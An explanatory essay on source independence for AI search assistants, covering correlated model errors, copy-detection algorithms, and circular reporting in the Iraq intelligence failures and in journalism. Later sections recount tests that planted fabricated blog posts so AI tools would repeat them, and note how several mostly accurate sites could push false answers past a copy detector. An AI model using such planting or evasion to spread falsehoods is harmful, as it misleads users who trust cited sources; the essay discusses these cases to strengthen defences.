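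If four pages say "safe" and one says "unsafe", an assistant that treated all five as independent would be 98% confident in "safe". If three of the four probably copied from the first, with c at 0.9, it should be only 55% confident. An assistant could easily drop the dissenting page as an outlier. The calculation assumes that people and models copy accurately, but a model that loses a "not" when it paraphrases a page creates a contradiction with no independent evidence behind it.

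### Followers and witnesses

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, reached the same result while asking how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Having more experts on one side does not always mean there is more evidence for it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, which is the case where c is 1. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but hearing from any number of them adds nothing to hearing from the guru.

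Goldman then shows that a follower who repeats the guru's opinions only 40% of the time also adds nothing, provided they are just as likely to repeat a false opinion as a true one. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. In the example above, the second page adds a little only because its author works independently one time in ten.

A second expert can provide better evidence than a careless copier in two ways. The expert can bypass the first expert, for instance by running a separate experiment, or can listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections the first expert missed, and agree only after answering them. A pharmacist who checks a claim before repeating it does the second. Suppose she copies 90% of true claims from the first page but only 60% of false ones, and otherwise works independently. Her agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.44,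 rather than 1.065 for a careless author, which gives a probability of 85%. She copies nearly as much as the careless author, but her agreement is stronger evidence because she is more likely to copy a claim if it is true.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we can assume experts are independent unless we have reason to think otherwise, so counting how many agree is a sensible default. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often take their views from a common third party, even when they don't influence each other directly. Goldman seems to me clearly right that independence shouldn't be the default assumption on the web.

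In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower might add evidence through the choice of whom to follow. If you know nothing about a guru, the fact that many sensible people picked her over her rivals is some evidence that she is reliable, even if they now repeat her word for word. An editor with good judgement who copies from a drug label rather than a forum post likewise gives you some evidence about the label, but a model that copies whatever its search index ranked first gives you evidence mainly about the index.

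Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, describe a murder inquiry in which one witness says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but that should not impress anyone if the witnesses have talked to each other, or if all three saw only the jacket and two inferred the rest. Bovens and Hartmann therefore count witnesses as independent only if each observes the fact they report and nothing else influences the report.

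The inference problem is easy to miss on the web because the pages don't repeat each other. One page might say that neither drug's label mentions an interaction, another that the combination is safe, and a third that the doses don't need to be spaced out. All three claims may rest on one label that doesn't mention an interaction.

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable witness answers at random. Claveau (2013) criticises this in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* and instead considers unreliable sources that are systematically biased. The difference matters for machine-generated pages because sources that answer at random will rarely agree on the same wrong answer when there are many to choose from, but sources with the same bias will do so regularly, even if they haven't seen each other's work.

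### When authorship stops mattering

The formula has no term for whether a person or a model wrote the page. An assistant that already knew h, f and c would learn nothing more from hearing that the author was a model. A page that reproduces a drug label word for word has a c of 1 and adds nothing to the label, even if a professor typed it. If a laboratory has a model write up its new measurements, c is 0 and the page should get full weight.

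An assistant hardly ever knows these numbers, but authorship can serve as a clue to them. Suppose, for illustration, that people who write such pages copy 30% of the time and models 90%, and that they are otherwise equally accurate. A person's agreeing page would then nearly double the odds, while a model's would multiply them by 1.065. If the assistant thought either kind of author equally likely and couldn't tell which wrote the page, it should multiply the odds by about 1.35. Detecting machine-generated pages would help a good deal in this example, but only because models copy more than people do, and nobody has measured that difference for the pages assistants cite.

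People copy a lot too. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) matched 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT, to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since many of the matching articles were missing from the sample. In a smaller labelled set of matched pairs, most of the copying came from news agencies, syndication and papers with the same owner. An assistant that discounted only machine-generated pages would still count these copies as separate reports.

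A page can also depend on the same evidence as the formula's starting odds, which reflect what the assistant's model learned in training. If the same model wrote the page from memory, treating the page as new evidence counts some of that training twice. This is a concern because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's errors more often when those errors match answers they were already inclined to give. Assistants may also favour text they wrote themselves, but the double counting would occur even without that preference.

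### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A page by a different model would be a better check if that model made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

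Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. If greater accuracy does make models' errors more alike, switching to more accurate models won't make the pages they generate more independent.

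In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

Human test-takers would also agree on their mistakes more often than chance, because people who write multiple-choice tests include tempting wrong answers on purpose. And the share of identical wrong answers doesn't measure how often both models are wrong at once, which can matter more. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they err independently and pick wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Raising the rate of identical wrong answers to 60% only lowers this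 to 96%. But if, at that 60% rate, the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, instead of a fifth, it falls to 92%.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that captures both effects. It takes the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and computes the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. This would be a better guide than Kim and colleagues' measure for an assistant deciding how much weight to give two pages that agree.

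AI models' forecasting errors appear to be more correlated than people's, though the comparison is rough. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses a formula from Clemen and Winkler to convert correlation into an equivalent number of independent sources. If k sources have normally distributed errors of equal size and correlation ρ, they are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones.

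By that formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5. Consulting more models with equally correlated errors would never raise the models' figure above 1.3.

Most of this evidence, though, is about models answering questions rather than writing web pages. A model that searches before writing a page may correct a misconception it learned in training, or it may copy one from the same top-ranked article that other models found. I expect two machine-generated pages to be less independent than two pages by people who don't know each other, but these studies don't show how much less.

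### Finding copies from shared mistakes

Pages rarely cite the sources they copied, so an assistant would have to infer them. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) developed a method for databases in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Since a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, if two sources share several mistakes, one probably copied the other.

Their example has five sources, S1 to S5, that list where five computer scientists work. Only S1 lists all five correctly. S4 and S5 copied from S3, with some changes.

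| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| S2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| S3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| S4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| S5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A simple majority gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because S3's mistakes count three times.

The algorithm first compares each pair of sources. Suppose, as Dong and colleagues did in a later test, that sources are wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Two independent sources then give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2²/100, or 0.0004, while a copier and its original do so with probability of about 0.16. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 400. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, since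 independent sources often agree on the truth. A difference divides them by 5, because only the 20% of entries that a copier doesn't copy can differ.

At this point the algorithm hasn't identified which answers are mistakes. Its initial estimate allows for each answer being right or wrong, so it also assigns a probability of 0.87 to copying between S1 and S2. For each pair among S3, S4 and S5, the probability is 0.99.

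Next it discounts the votes. The first source to give an answer gets a full vote. Each later source's vote is the probability that it gave the answer independently of the sources already counted. This probability is the product of 1 − c × P over those sources, where P is the probability that the later source and the one already counted are dependent. For example, if three sources agree, each pair has a P of 0.4, and c is 0.8, their votes are 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14 instead of 3.

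The algorithm then treats the answer with the most votes as true and repeats the calculation using those answers. In the first round, Google gets slightly more votes than UW as Halevy's employer. S1 and S2 now share only correct answers, so the probability that they are dependent drops to 0.18, while S3, S4 and S5 still share mistakes and still look dependent. In the second round, Google wins by 1.85 votes to 1.25. The answer for Carey is still wrong because S1 and S2 disagree about him. A fuller version of the algorithm also gives more weight to sources that have been right about other things, and in its fourth round it chooses S1's answer for Carey too.

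Dong and colleagues tested this on author lists for computer science books from 877 online bookstores, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple majority vote was right for 71 books. Weighting stores by accuracy alone raised this to 79, discounting copies alone to 83, and doing both to 87. The stores that others seemed to copy most were large but not especially accurate, and a vote among the top ten was right only 58% of the time.

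Shared mistakes are a better clue to copying than shared oddities are. Bovens and Hartmann's *Testimony* (2003) discusses why an implausible report from several independent witnesses can deserve more confidence than a plausible one. Roughly, witnesses who were guessing would be unlikely to give the same strange story. But copying would also explain the agreement. If two websites give the same unusual dose, an assistant needs to compare them on other questions before it can tell whether they confirm each other.

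The method also has a weakness that matters for machine-generated sites. Dong and colleagues added dishonest sources to a simulation with 25 others and counted how many it took to overturn a true answer. A thousand sources that copied everything from one leader couldn't do it. Six were enough when they copied only half their answers, and four were enough when they copied 80% but were otherwise accurate. A publisher with several mostly accurate sites that don't look too much alike could therefore get false answers past this algorithm.

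It also needs sources that answer many of the same questions. Only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores shared ten or more books. The websites an assistant cites probably overlap even less, since most of the domains in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit appeared only once. Nine pages about one pair of drugs contain far too few answers to compare. A search company could extract claims from its whole index and look for copying there, but that's a much bigger job than weighing sources when a user asks a question.

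### Weighting sources by reliability

Newer retrieval methods often estimate reliability without checking whether sources copy one another. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) have a model answer a set of factual questions from each source's documents separately. They score each source by how often its answers match the majority, then repeat the vote and the scoring, weighting each source by its score, until the scores settle. To answer a user's question, the system takes a weighted vote among the few most reliable sources that have relevant documents.

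In one example, two sources give November 2018 as the start of the eighth season of the television series *Shameless*, and a third gives November 2017. The method had estimated the reliability of the first two at 0.26 and 0.32 and that of the third at 0.89, so it correctly chose 2017. Its estimates for real people were also fairly close. It estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, and the actual figure was 16.5%. For an account that posts breaking news, it estimated 66%, and the actual figure was 74%.

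The method rewards sources for agreeing, so sources that copy each other can score well. If six of nine sources repeat one model's answers, those answers win the first vote, and the six sources then get high scores for having agreed with the result. Dong and colleagues had found this problem in 2009, when methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple majority vote on a simulated set of sources in which four-fifths were copiers. Hwang and colleagues also say that their method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to check against.

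Berti-Equille, who co-authored the 2009 algorithm, tested the problem on AI models in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026). The study used 13 question-answering agents built on five base models. Six of the agents used the same small model, Llama 3.2, and were the least accurate. Standard methods ranked these six as the most reliable because they agreed with one another.

Looking for shared mistakes doesn't solve this, because the algorithm has to estimate which answers are mistakes. If the group of similar agents is large enough to win the vote, its errors become the estimated truth, and its members no longer seem to share any errors. Berti-Equille instead counts agents with the same base model as about one vote, or discounts agents that often agree with each other, whether or not they are right. On 10,000 questions from a general knowledge test, this achieved 70.7% accuracy,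 compared with 67.4% for a simple majority vote.

But discounting can do harm. Berti-Equille tested 2,852 pools of agents and found that discounting the largest group of similar agents helped when that group was weaker than the rest and hurt when it was the strongest. No statistic that Berti-Equille tried could distinguish the two cases without some known answers. With 20 known answers, picking the single best agent beat every method of combining the agents' answers on three of the four tests. An assistant's designers may therefore do better to check frequently cited sites against a few established facts than to keep refining how the assistant combines the sites' claims.

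Counting each base model once would also require knowing which model wrote each page, which is harder than knowing that some model did.

### Would these methods catch a paraphrase?

The 2009 algorithm compares answers rather than wording, so paraphrasing wouldn't stop it from detecting a copy if software could extract the claims accurately. If it wrongly classified two models with the same misconception as copiers, the error wouldn't matter much, because their agreement should be discounted either way. Reliability weighting doesn't check for copies, so it can't detect paraphrased ones.

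Ordinary duplicate detection finds copies by comparing words. Metales and colleagues broke each news article into overlapping runs of five words and linked two articles if they shared at least 60% of these runs. This method caught 92% of lightly edited reprints. Three language models then each reworded 200 articles, and the method caught none of the 600 rewrites.

Metales and colleagues had more success with a test based on names, dates, figures and quotations. A rewrite usually keeps these, while a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to add another witness or a new number. If fewer than 40% of the items in the later article are new, it is classified as a copy. The test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. When the researchers told a model to add invented details, the test still caught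 about three-quarters of the rewrites.

The test did badly on real journalism, though. It identified 17% of 63 articles that journalists had based on the same source as an earlier article, because the journalists had added other names and figures. On health pages, it may make the opposite mistake. Two pharmacists writing independently about Zofran and bisacodyl would mention the same two drugs and perhaps the same regulator, and the test might well classify one page as a copy of the other. There is also often no single original to compare, because a model has generated the page from its training or combined several pages.

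Models seem more likely to accept a false claim when several sources paraphrase it. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, accepted 21% of them after one report and 90% after three identical copies from different outlets. For the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance, but Gemini accepted all the claims when the three reports were worded differently. *EchoSpec* (2026), which trains search agents to resist repetition, cites earlier work in which research agents also treated paraphrases of a false claim as independent sources.

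Metales and colleagues tested a possible remedy by adding a note telling models that three identical reports came from one source. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected all the true ones, so it responded to the note as a warning instead of counting the three reports as one. The note had little effect on two smaller models.

Shao and colleagues tested newer models with an instruction to count each source once. Two sources each issue three reports, each report has a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt states how strongly reports from the same source depend on each other, so the correct answer can be calculated exactly. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth one independent report if they are perfect copies, 1.7 if the correlation between them is 0.3, and three if their errors are independent. When the errors were independent, Claude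 Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which moved their answers further from the correct ones.

This affects the proposal to trace each claim to its origin and count that origin once. That works for pages that only repeat a drug label, but if six pharmacists each read the label and also draw on what they have seen in practice, counting them as one source discards the evidence from their practice. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) partly addresses this problem in its instructions for grading search agents. Separate interviews, experiments or datasets count as separate "evidence roots" even when they concern the same event, while a page that only summarises other reports does not count as a root.

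*Grading the Narrators* (2026) applies a stricter rule, modeled on how Islamic scholars grade the chains of people who passed down a saying. Its software rates a claim higher when a second chain of sources supports it, unless the two chains share an upstream source or a family of language models. In tests of both exceptions, the software withheld the higher rating. It can do this because it has a record of each chain, whereas a typical machine-generated web page doesn't identify the model that wrote it or the pages that model used.

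## Circular reporting in intelligence and journalism

Spies and reporters call it circular reporting when one claim arrives through several channels and people mistake each repetition for separate evidence. They were making this mistake long before search assistants did. Two claims about Iraqi weapons from before the 2003 invasion are unusually well-documented examples, because official inquiries later traced how they spread.

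### Uranium from Niger

In October 2001 the CIA reported that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. A second report, in February 2002, added what was supposedly the verbatim text of the agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, both reports came from the same foreign intelligence service, which many news reports identified as Italy's. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from a 2005 inquiry for the US president, counts three such reports and describes the supposed deal as one for 500 tons, signed by the two countries in July 2000.

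Several sources then seemed to confirm the reports. One of the reports mentioned that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican had planned to visit Niger, and American files from 1999 already described preparations for that trip. A former prime minister of Niger told a US envoy that he knew of no uranium contract, but that in June 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. In September 2002 the British government announced that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. French intelligence had made a similar assessment.

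The three CIA reports all rested on forged documents. An Italian journalist gave papers about the deal to the US embassy in Rome on October 9, 2002, and the State Department's intelligence bureau warned that month that they looked false. CIA analysts did not get copies until months later. In the meantime, intelligence officials kept answering questions from the Pentagon and the National Security Council with the original reporting and left out the doubts. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the papers, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The agency's head told the UN Security Council on March 7, 2003 that the papers were forged, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

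The French assessment added no independent evidence. Talking Points Memo quotes a passage from the Senate Intelligence Committee's report according to which the US government learned on March 4, 2003, that the French had relied on the same documents. Anyone counting the countries that made the claim would have mistakenly counted France as a second independent source. There was separate evidence of the ambassador's trip, but a false story can include true details, so confirming the trip did not confirm the rest.

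The British claim is harder to classify. Lord Butler's inquiry concluded in July 2004 that Britain had other intelligence about Iraq and Niger and that the forgeries did not undermine its claim, but outsiders can't check this because the sources are secret. An assistant has much the same problem when a page makes a claim without citing a source.

The CIA eventually learned how much of its case depended on the forgeries. It recalled the three reports in April 2003, and in June its analysts told the director that they no longer saw "sufficient other reporting" to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. An assistant could test an answer the same way, by removing one original source and everything derived from it, then checking whether the remaining evidence still supports the answer.

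In its *Niger Conclusions*, the Senate committee found that until the documents arrived in October 2002, analysts could reasonably suspect that Iraq was seeking uranium. They could not have traced the claim any further before then, but they did not do so for months after the documents made it possible.

### Curveball

The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A foreign intelligence service questioned him but would not let the Americans question him. It passed its notes to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent almost 100 reports from him to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001.

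The agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and it attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". There were three other sources, but each had supplied only one report. One recanted a year later, and another was an exile whom the DIA had already declared a fabricator. The WMD Commission found a similar problem in the president's short daily briefs, where a "daily drumbeat" of reports on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from one source.

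Much of the other corroboration would have looked the same if Curveball had been lying. American contractors built a laboratory to his design and it worked, but this showed only that such a laboratory was possible. Satellite images and other technical intelligence confirmed that buildings he described existed. A CIA officer who argued against relying on him in December 2002 pointed out that this proved he had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work at the site. She also suspected that some of his knowledge could have come from public sources.

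After the invasion, the evidence became circular in a stricter sense. Troops found two trailers, which the CIA described in May 2003 as probable mobile weapons plants and as evidence that Iraq had hidden a programme. In photographs of the trailers, Curveball identified components like those he had described. The trailers then seemed to confirm his story, even though it was his story that had made them look like laboratories. Inspectors later concluded that the trailers almost certainly produced hydrogen.

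Nobody in the chain felt responsible for checking Curveball. DIA officials considered themselves a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts, who could judge only whether his account was consistent and technically plausible. A CIA division chief heard over lunch in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed there were other sources. Two foreign services noted in 2001 that a wall blocked the route his trailers supposedly took, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put it up to deceive satellites. When CIA officers questioned Curveball in person in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

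Curveball's case differs from Niger in that the other sources may not have copied him. Post-war investigators found no link between him and the exile group that had supplied the known fabricator. An analyst who counted origins would have counted four instead of a hundred, and would still have been wrong. The agencies also needed to judge how reliable each origin was, and they already knew that one of the four was worthless.

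### Grading the source and the claim

Intelligence services have a method for grading reports called the Admiralty Code. The British Admiralty's naval intelligence division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An officer gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
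| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed, or completely credible |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Pangea Research explains in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* that a B2 rating means the source has a strong record and the report fits what others have reported, but nobody has independently confirmed it. The source and the report are graded separately because a good source can pass on a rumour and a habitual liar can be right.

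The letter F is for sources with no record, unlike E, which is for those with a bad one. Curveball was new, so an F for him and perhaps a 2 for his plausible story would have given readers more information than the joint estimate did. The estimate called him "credible". The agencies apparently meant only that what he described was technically possible, but the Commission thought a lay reader would take the word as a judgement of the man.

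The code is weaker against hidden copying. An older NATO standard reserved the number 1 for information that came from a different source than the existing reports. An officer can apply that rule only if they know where each report came from. An officer who had the French assessment of Niger but didn't know which documents it was based on could in good faith have upgraded the claim to a 1.

People also find it hard to assign the two grades independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that graders mostly gave matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3. Work by Miron, Patten and Halpin a decade later suggests that graders let the source's reputation influence the number, but not the reverse. If so, the number often repeats the letter, and a reader who sees a B2 may count one judgement twice.

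Readers of the codes are also inconsistent. In 1975 Samet asked US army captains which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, given a report on each camp with its own code. In a second task, the captains assigned a probability to each code. For a third of the comparisons, the two sets of answers conflicted or did not clearly match, and the vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

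Evidence is mixed on whether analysts are less consistent when the letter and the number point in opposite directions. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) found that analysts' repeated ratings of the same code varied more in such cases. But in a later experiment that measured error differently, 74 Canadian and British analysts were least consistent when the letter and number agreed, so the earlier result may reflect the measure used.

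The same 74 analysts compared A5, an improbable claim from a completely reliable source, with E1, a confirmed claim from an unreliable source. They thought the E1 information was more likely to be accurate but the A5 information was more trustworthy, although both questions were about the information rather than the source. So if an assistant shows a single "trustworthiness" score, users may think it rates the website even when the designers meant it to rate the claim.

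### Citing the origin and recalling false reports

Two directives from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), both from January 2015, cover what the Admiralty Code leaves out. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) tells analysts to cite "the most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. An analyst who learned of a claim from a French summary of an Italian report should therefore cite the Italian report, if it is available. Two claims with the same origin then have the same citation, so the reader can see the overlap.

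Analysts should also describe each source in words, including its access to the facts, its motives and possible biases, and whether anyone has validated it. For Curveball, such a description could have mentioned that no American agency had direct access to him. The directive strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary of the sources as a group, covering which of them matter most to the main judgements and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". This summary is the natural place to note that three reports share one origin, but analysts may skip it.

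ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or ICD 203, sets nine standards for analysis. The first is to describe the quality and credibility of sources. Others require analysts to separate reported information from assumptions and to consider alternative explanations. These apply to the wall in the Curveball case, because the idea that Iraq had built it as a deception was an assumption that kept the evidence from counting against his story.

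According to Federal News Network, a December 2024 ODNI standard covers how US intelligence officers should cite generative AI systems and AI-generated reporting, and calls on agencies to limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source data. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* describes the standard as requiring descriptions of source quality in a full assessment, but only the origin of each item in a daily media summary. An AI assistant could similarly give more detail about its sources when answering a question about two drugs than when answering one about restaurants.

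Good citations matter most when a source turns out to be false, as with the exile in the mobile-laboratory story. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice calling him a fabricator, but it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise that the report was his, which was not always obvious from the text. Two months later, his claim reappeared in finished intelligence. From there it went into the October estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to vet the speech without realising that one of its claims was his.

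The DIA has since begun reissuing a fabricator's reports with the warning attached, but in 2005 the agencies still had no way to find, and therefore correct, every briefing that had relied on a given report. ODNI now has a technical format for recording citations by computer, which should make those briefings easier to find. Even when a correction arrives, it may have little effect. One pair of experiments suggests that analysts with a lot of material to work through revise their judgements less after learning about a source's reliability.

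### Two sources and one press release

Journalists have a simpler rule. During the Watergate investigation, Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein of the *Washington Post* came to require two sources before the paper would print any allegation of a crime. The rule protects well against a single liar or a misheard remark, but not against two sources who both heard the claim from the same person.

In May 2004 the *New York Times* published a note to readers about its coverage of Iraqi weapons. Its reporters had taken stories from Iraqi exiles, and US officials had often eagerly confirmed them. But officials had sometimes fallen for misinformation from those same exiles. A reporter who called a defector and then an official had satisfied the two-source rule, even though both accounts may have come from the same exile group.

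Newspapers also copy routinely. Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin of Cardiff University examined 2,207 stories from British national newspapers in 2006 and found that 60% relied wholly or mainly on news agencies or press releases. Newspapers can reasonably print agency copy, which is often accurate, but the blogger tferdinand points out in *When the Internet Lies to AI* that ten links in an assistant's answer may all lead to copies of one press release.

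An error on Wikipedia can acquire a respectable source after the fact. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a student in New York, edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. British newspapers and a book from the University of Chicago Press went on to use the name. By the time Eric Randall told the story in the *New Yorker* in 2014, Wikipedia cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article to support it.

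Circular reporting can happen within days. In February 2009, someone added "Wilhelm" to the long list of first names in the Wikipedia article on Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, who was about to become Germany's economics minister. Several news outlets copied the list. When Wikipedia's editors questioned the name, its defenders could cite Spiegel Online, which had taken it from Wikipedia.

In both cases, people could find the origin because Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit. If a name appears nowhere before the day someone added it, later uses probably derive from that edit. An assistant could look for a claim's earliest appearance in the same way, but most web pages have no edit history or even a date.

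### Loops through AI-written pages

The AI version of the Wikipedia loop starts when a false claim appears on a machine-written page and an assistant retrieves it. The clearest demonstrations so far are deliberate tests. In January 2026 the blogger lilyraynyc (*The AI Slop Loop*) published an AI-generated article about a Google search ranking update that never happened, including the detail that Google approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews were presenting the update as real, though no other site had reported it. Other sites then picked up the story, and the blogger deleted the article to stop the story from spreading.

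A BBC journalist did something similar with a blog post full of invented facts, which ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews soon repeated, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). The OECD labels its summary of the incident as AI-generated, so an analyst following ICD 206 would cite the BBC instead. These tests show that one false page can be enough to make AI tools repeat its claims when no other page covers the topic. They provide little evidence about well-covered subjects, where a false page has to compete with accurate ones.

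The coati really does become "also known as" the Brazilian aardvark once enough people call it that, but repetition cannot make an invented disease real. The inventors of one such disease, bixonimania, posted fake preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. Pacheco-Torgal (2026) recounts that Perplexity put its prevalence at one in 90,000 people and ChatGPT offered to compare symptoms. A peer-reviewed paper in *Cureus* then cited one of the preprints and described the disease as a real condition linked to blue light. The journal retracted the paper on March 30, 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. The fact-checking network SEE Check notes that further papers could have cited the original, creating several seemingly independent sources. An assistant could by then already have linked to both a preprint and a journal article that came from the same hoax.

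Accidental cases are harder to document, because someone has to notice the error and then find out where the assistant got it. The best example is ChatGPT's use of Grokipedia for the debunked details about Richard Evans, in which a machine-written error reached users through another company's model. Nobody has yet published a case that traces an accidental error from one model's answer to a web page and back into the same model's answers, although self-authored references make this possible.

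Techdirt reported in June 2026 that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in two months. None of the five exists. An AI assistant that traced one of these quotations would seem to succeed, because it would reach a named person at a real organisation. It would have to check the group's staff list to discover that the attribution was false.

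Invented references cause the same trouble in scholarship. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that a team under Maxim Topaz checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published since January 2023 and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about one in 24,000. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. Fabrication is still rare enough for an assistant to follow references in most papers with confidence, but the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* cites an analysis in which one in 277 papers from 2026 had at least one fabricated reference.

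Corrections don't reliably reach assistants either. In March 2026 fake videos showed two rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister, and fact-checkers exposed them. Months later, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally known artists had criticised the prime minister. The chatbots confidently answered yes in 11 of 24 responses. The question did not mention the videos, so a chatbot may have been referring to something else, which weakens this evidence. Claude, for example, named the singer Serj Tankian, though the journalists could find no such criticism from him either. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims about wars, royal quarrels and AI-made images, both before and after it published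 corrections. Like the DIA's notice about the fabricator, these corrections existed but were not attached to the claims.

### What an assistant can borrow

An assistant could grade sites and claims separately, as the Admiralty Code requires, with a letter for the site's record and a number for how well other evidence supports the claim. Many pages would have to get an F, which means reliability can't be judged, because most of the sites that assistants cite come up too rarely to have a record. The assessment would then depend mostly on the number, but human graders tend to pick a number that matches the letter. Designers could try to keep a model from doing the same by hiding the site's name when it grades the claim.

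The instruction to cite the most original source applies to AI assistants too. Before citing a drug label that several pages repeat, an assistant should open the label and check that it says what the pages claim. This check is useful even if the pages copied the label accurately, because the label may have changed since. CIA analysts erred on Niger by relying on reports about documents they could have read.

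tferdinand suggests counting documents, domains, primary sources and independent confirmations separately. In the Niger case, the three CIA reports and the French assessment make four documents from two foreign services, with one primary source and no independent confirmation. An assistant that displayed only the number of documents would repeat the mistake in the president's daily briefs.

Assistants could handle recalls better than the DIA did in 2002. A search company can attach a retraction or fact-check to a page in its index, so that models always retrieve the two together. If the company also records which pages each answer relied on, it could find the answers that a false page had affected and warn the users, whereas the intelligence agencies could not manage to "walk back" their old briefings.

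Other parts of the practice depend on having a source that can be checked again. The CIA could eventually read the Niger papers and question Curveball. When a model has written a claim from its training, there may be no document to open and no witness to interview, and asking the same model again will probably produce the same answer. The Admiralty Code at least has a suitable grade for such a claim, 6. An assistant that used it would tell the user that it could not judge the claim, rather than treating the page as confirmation or as false.

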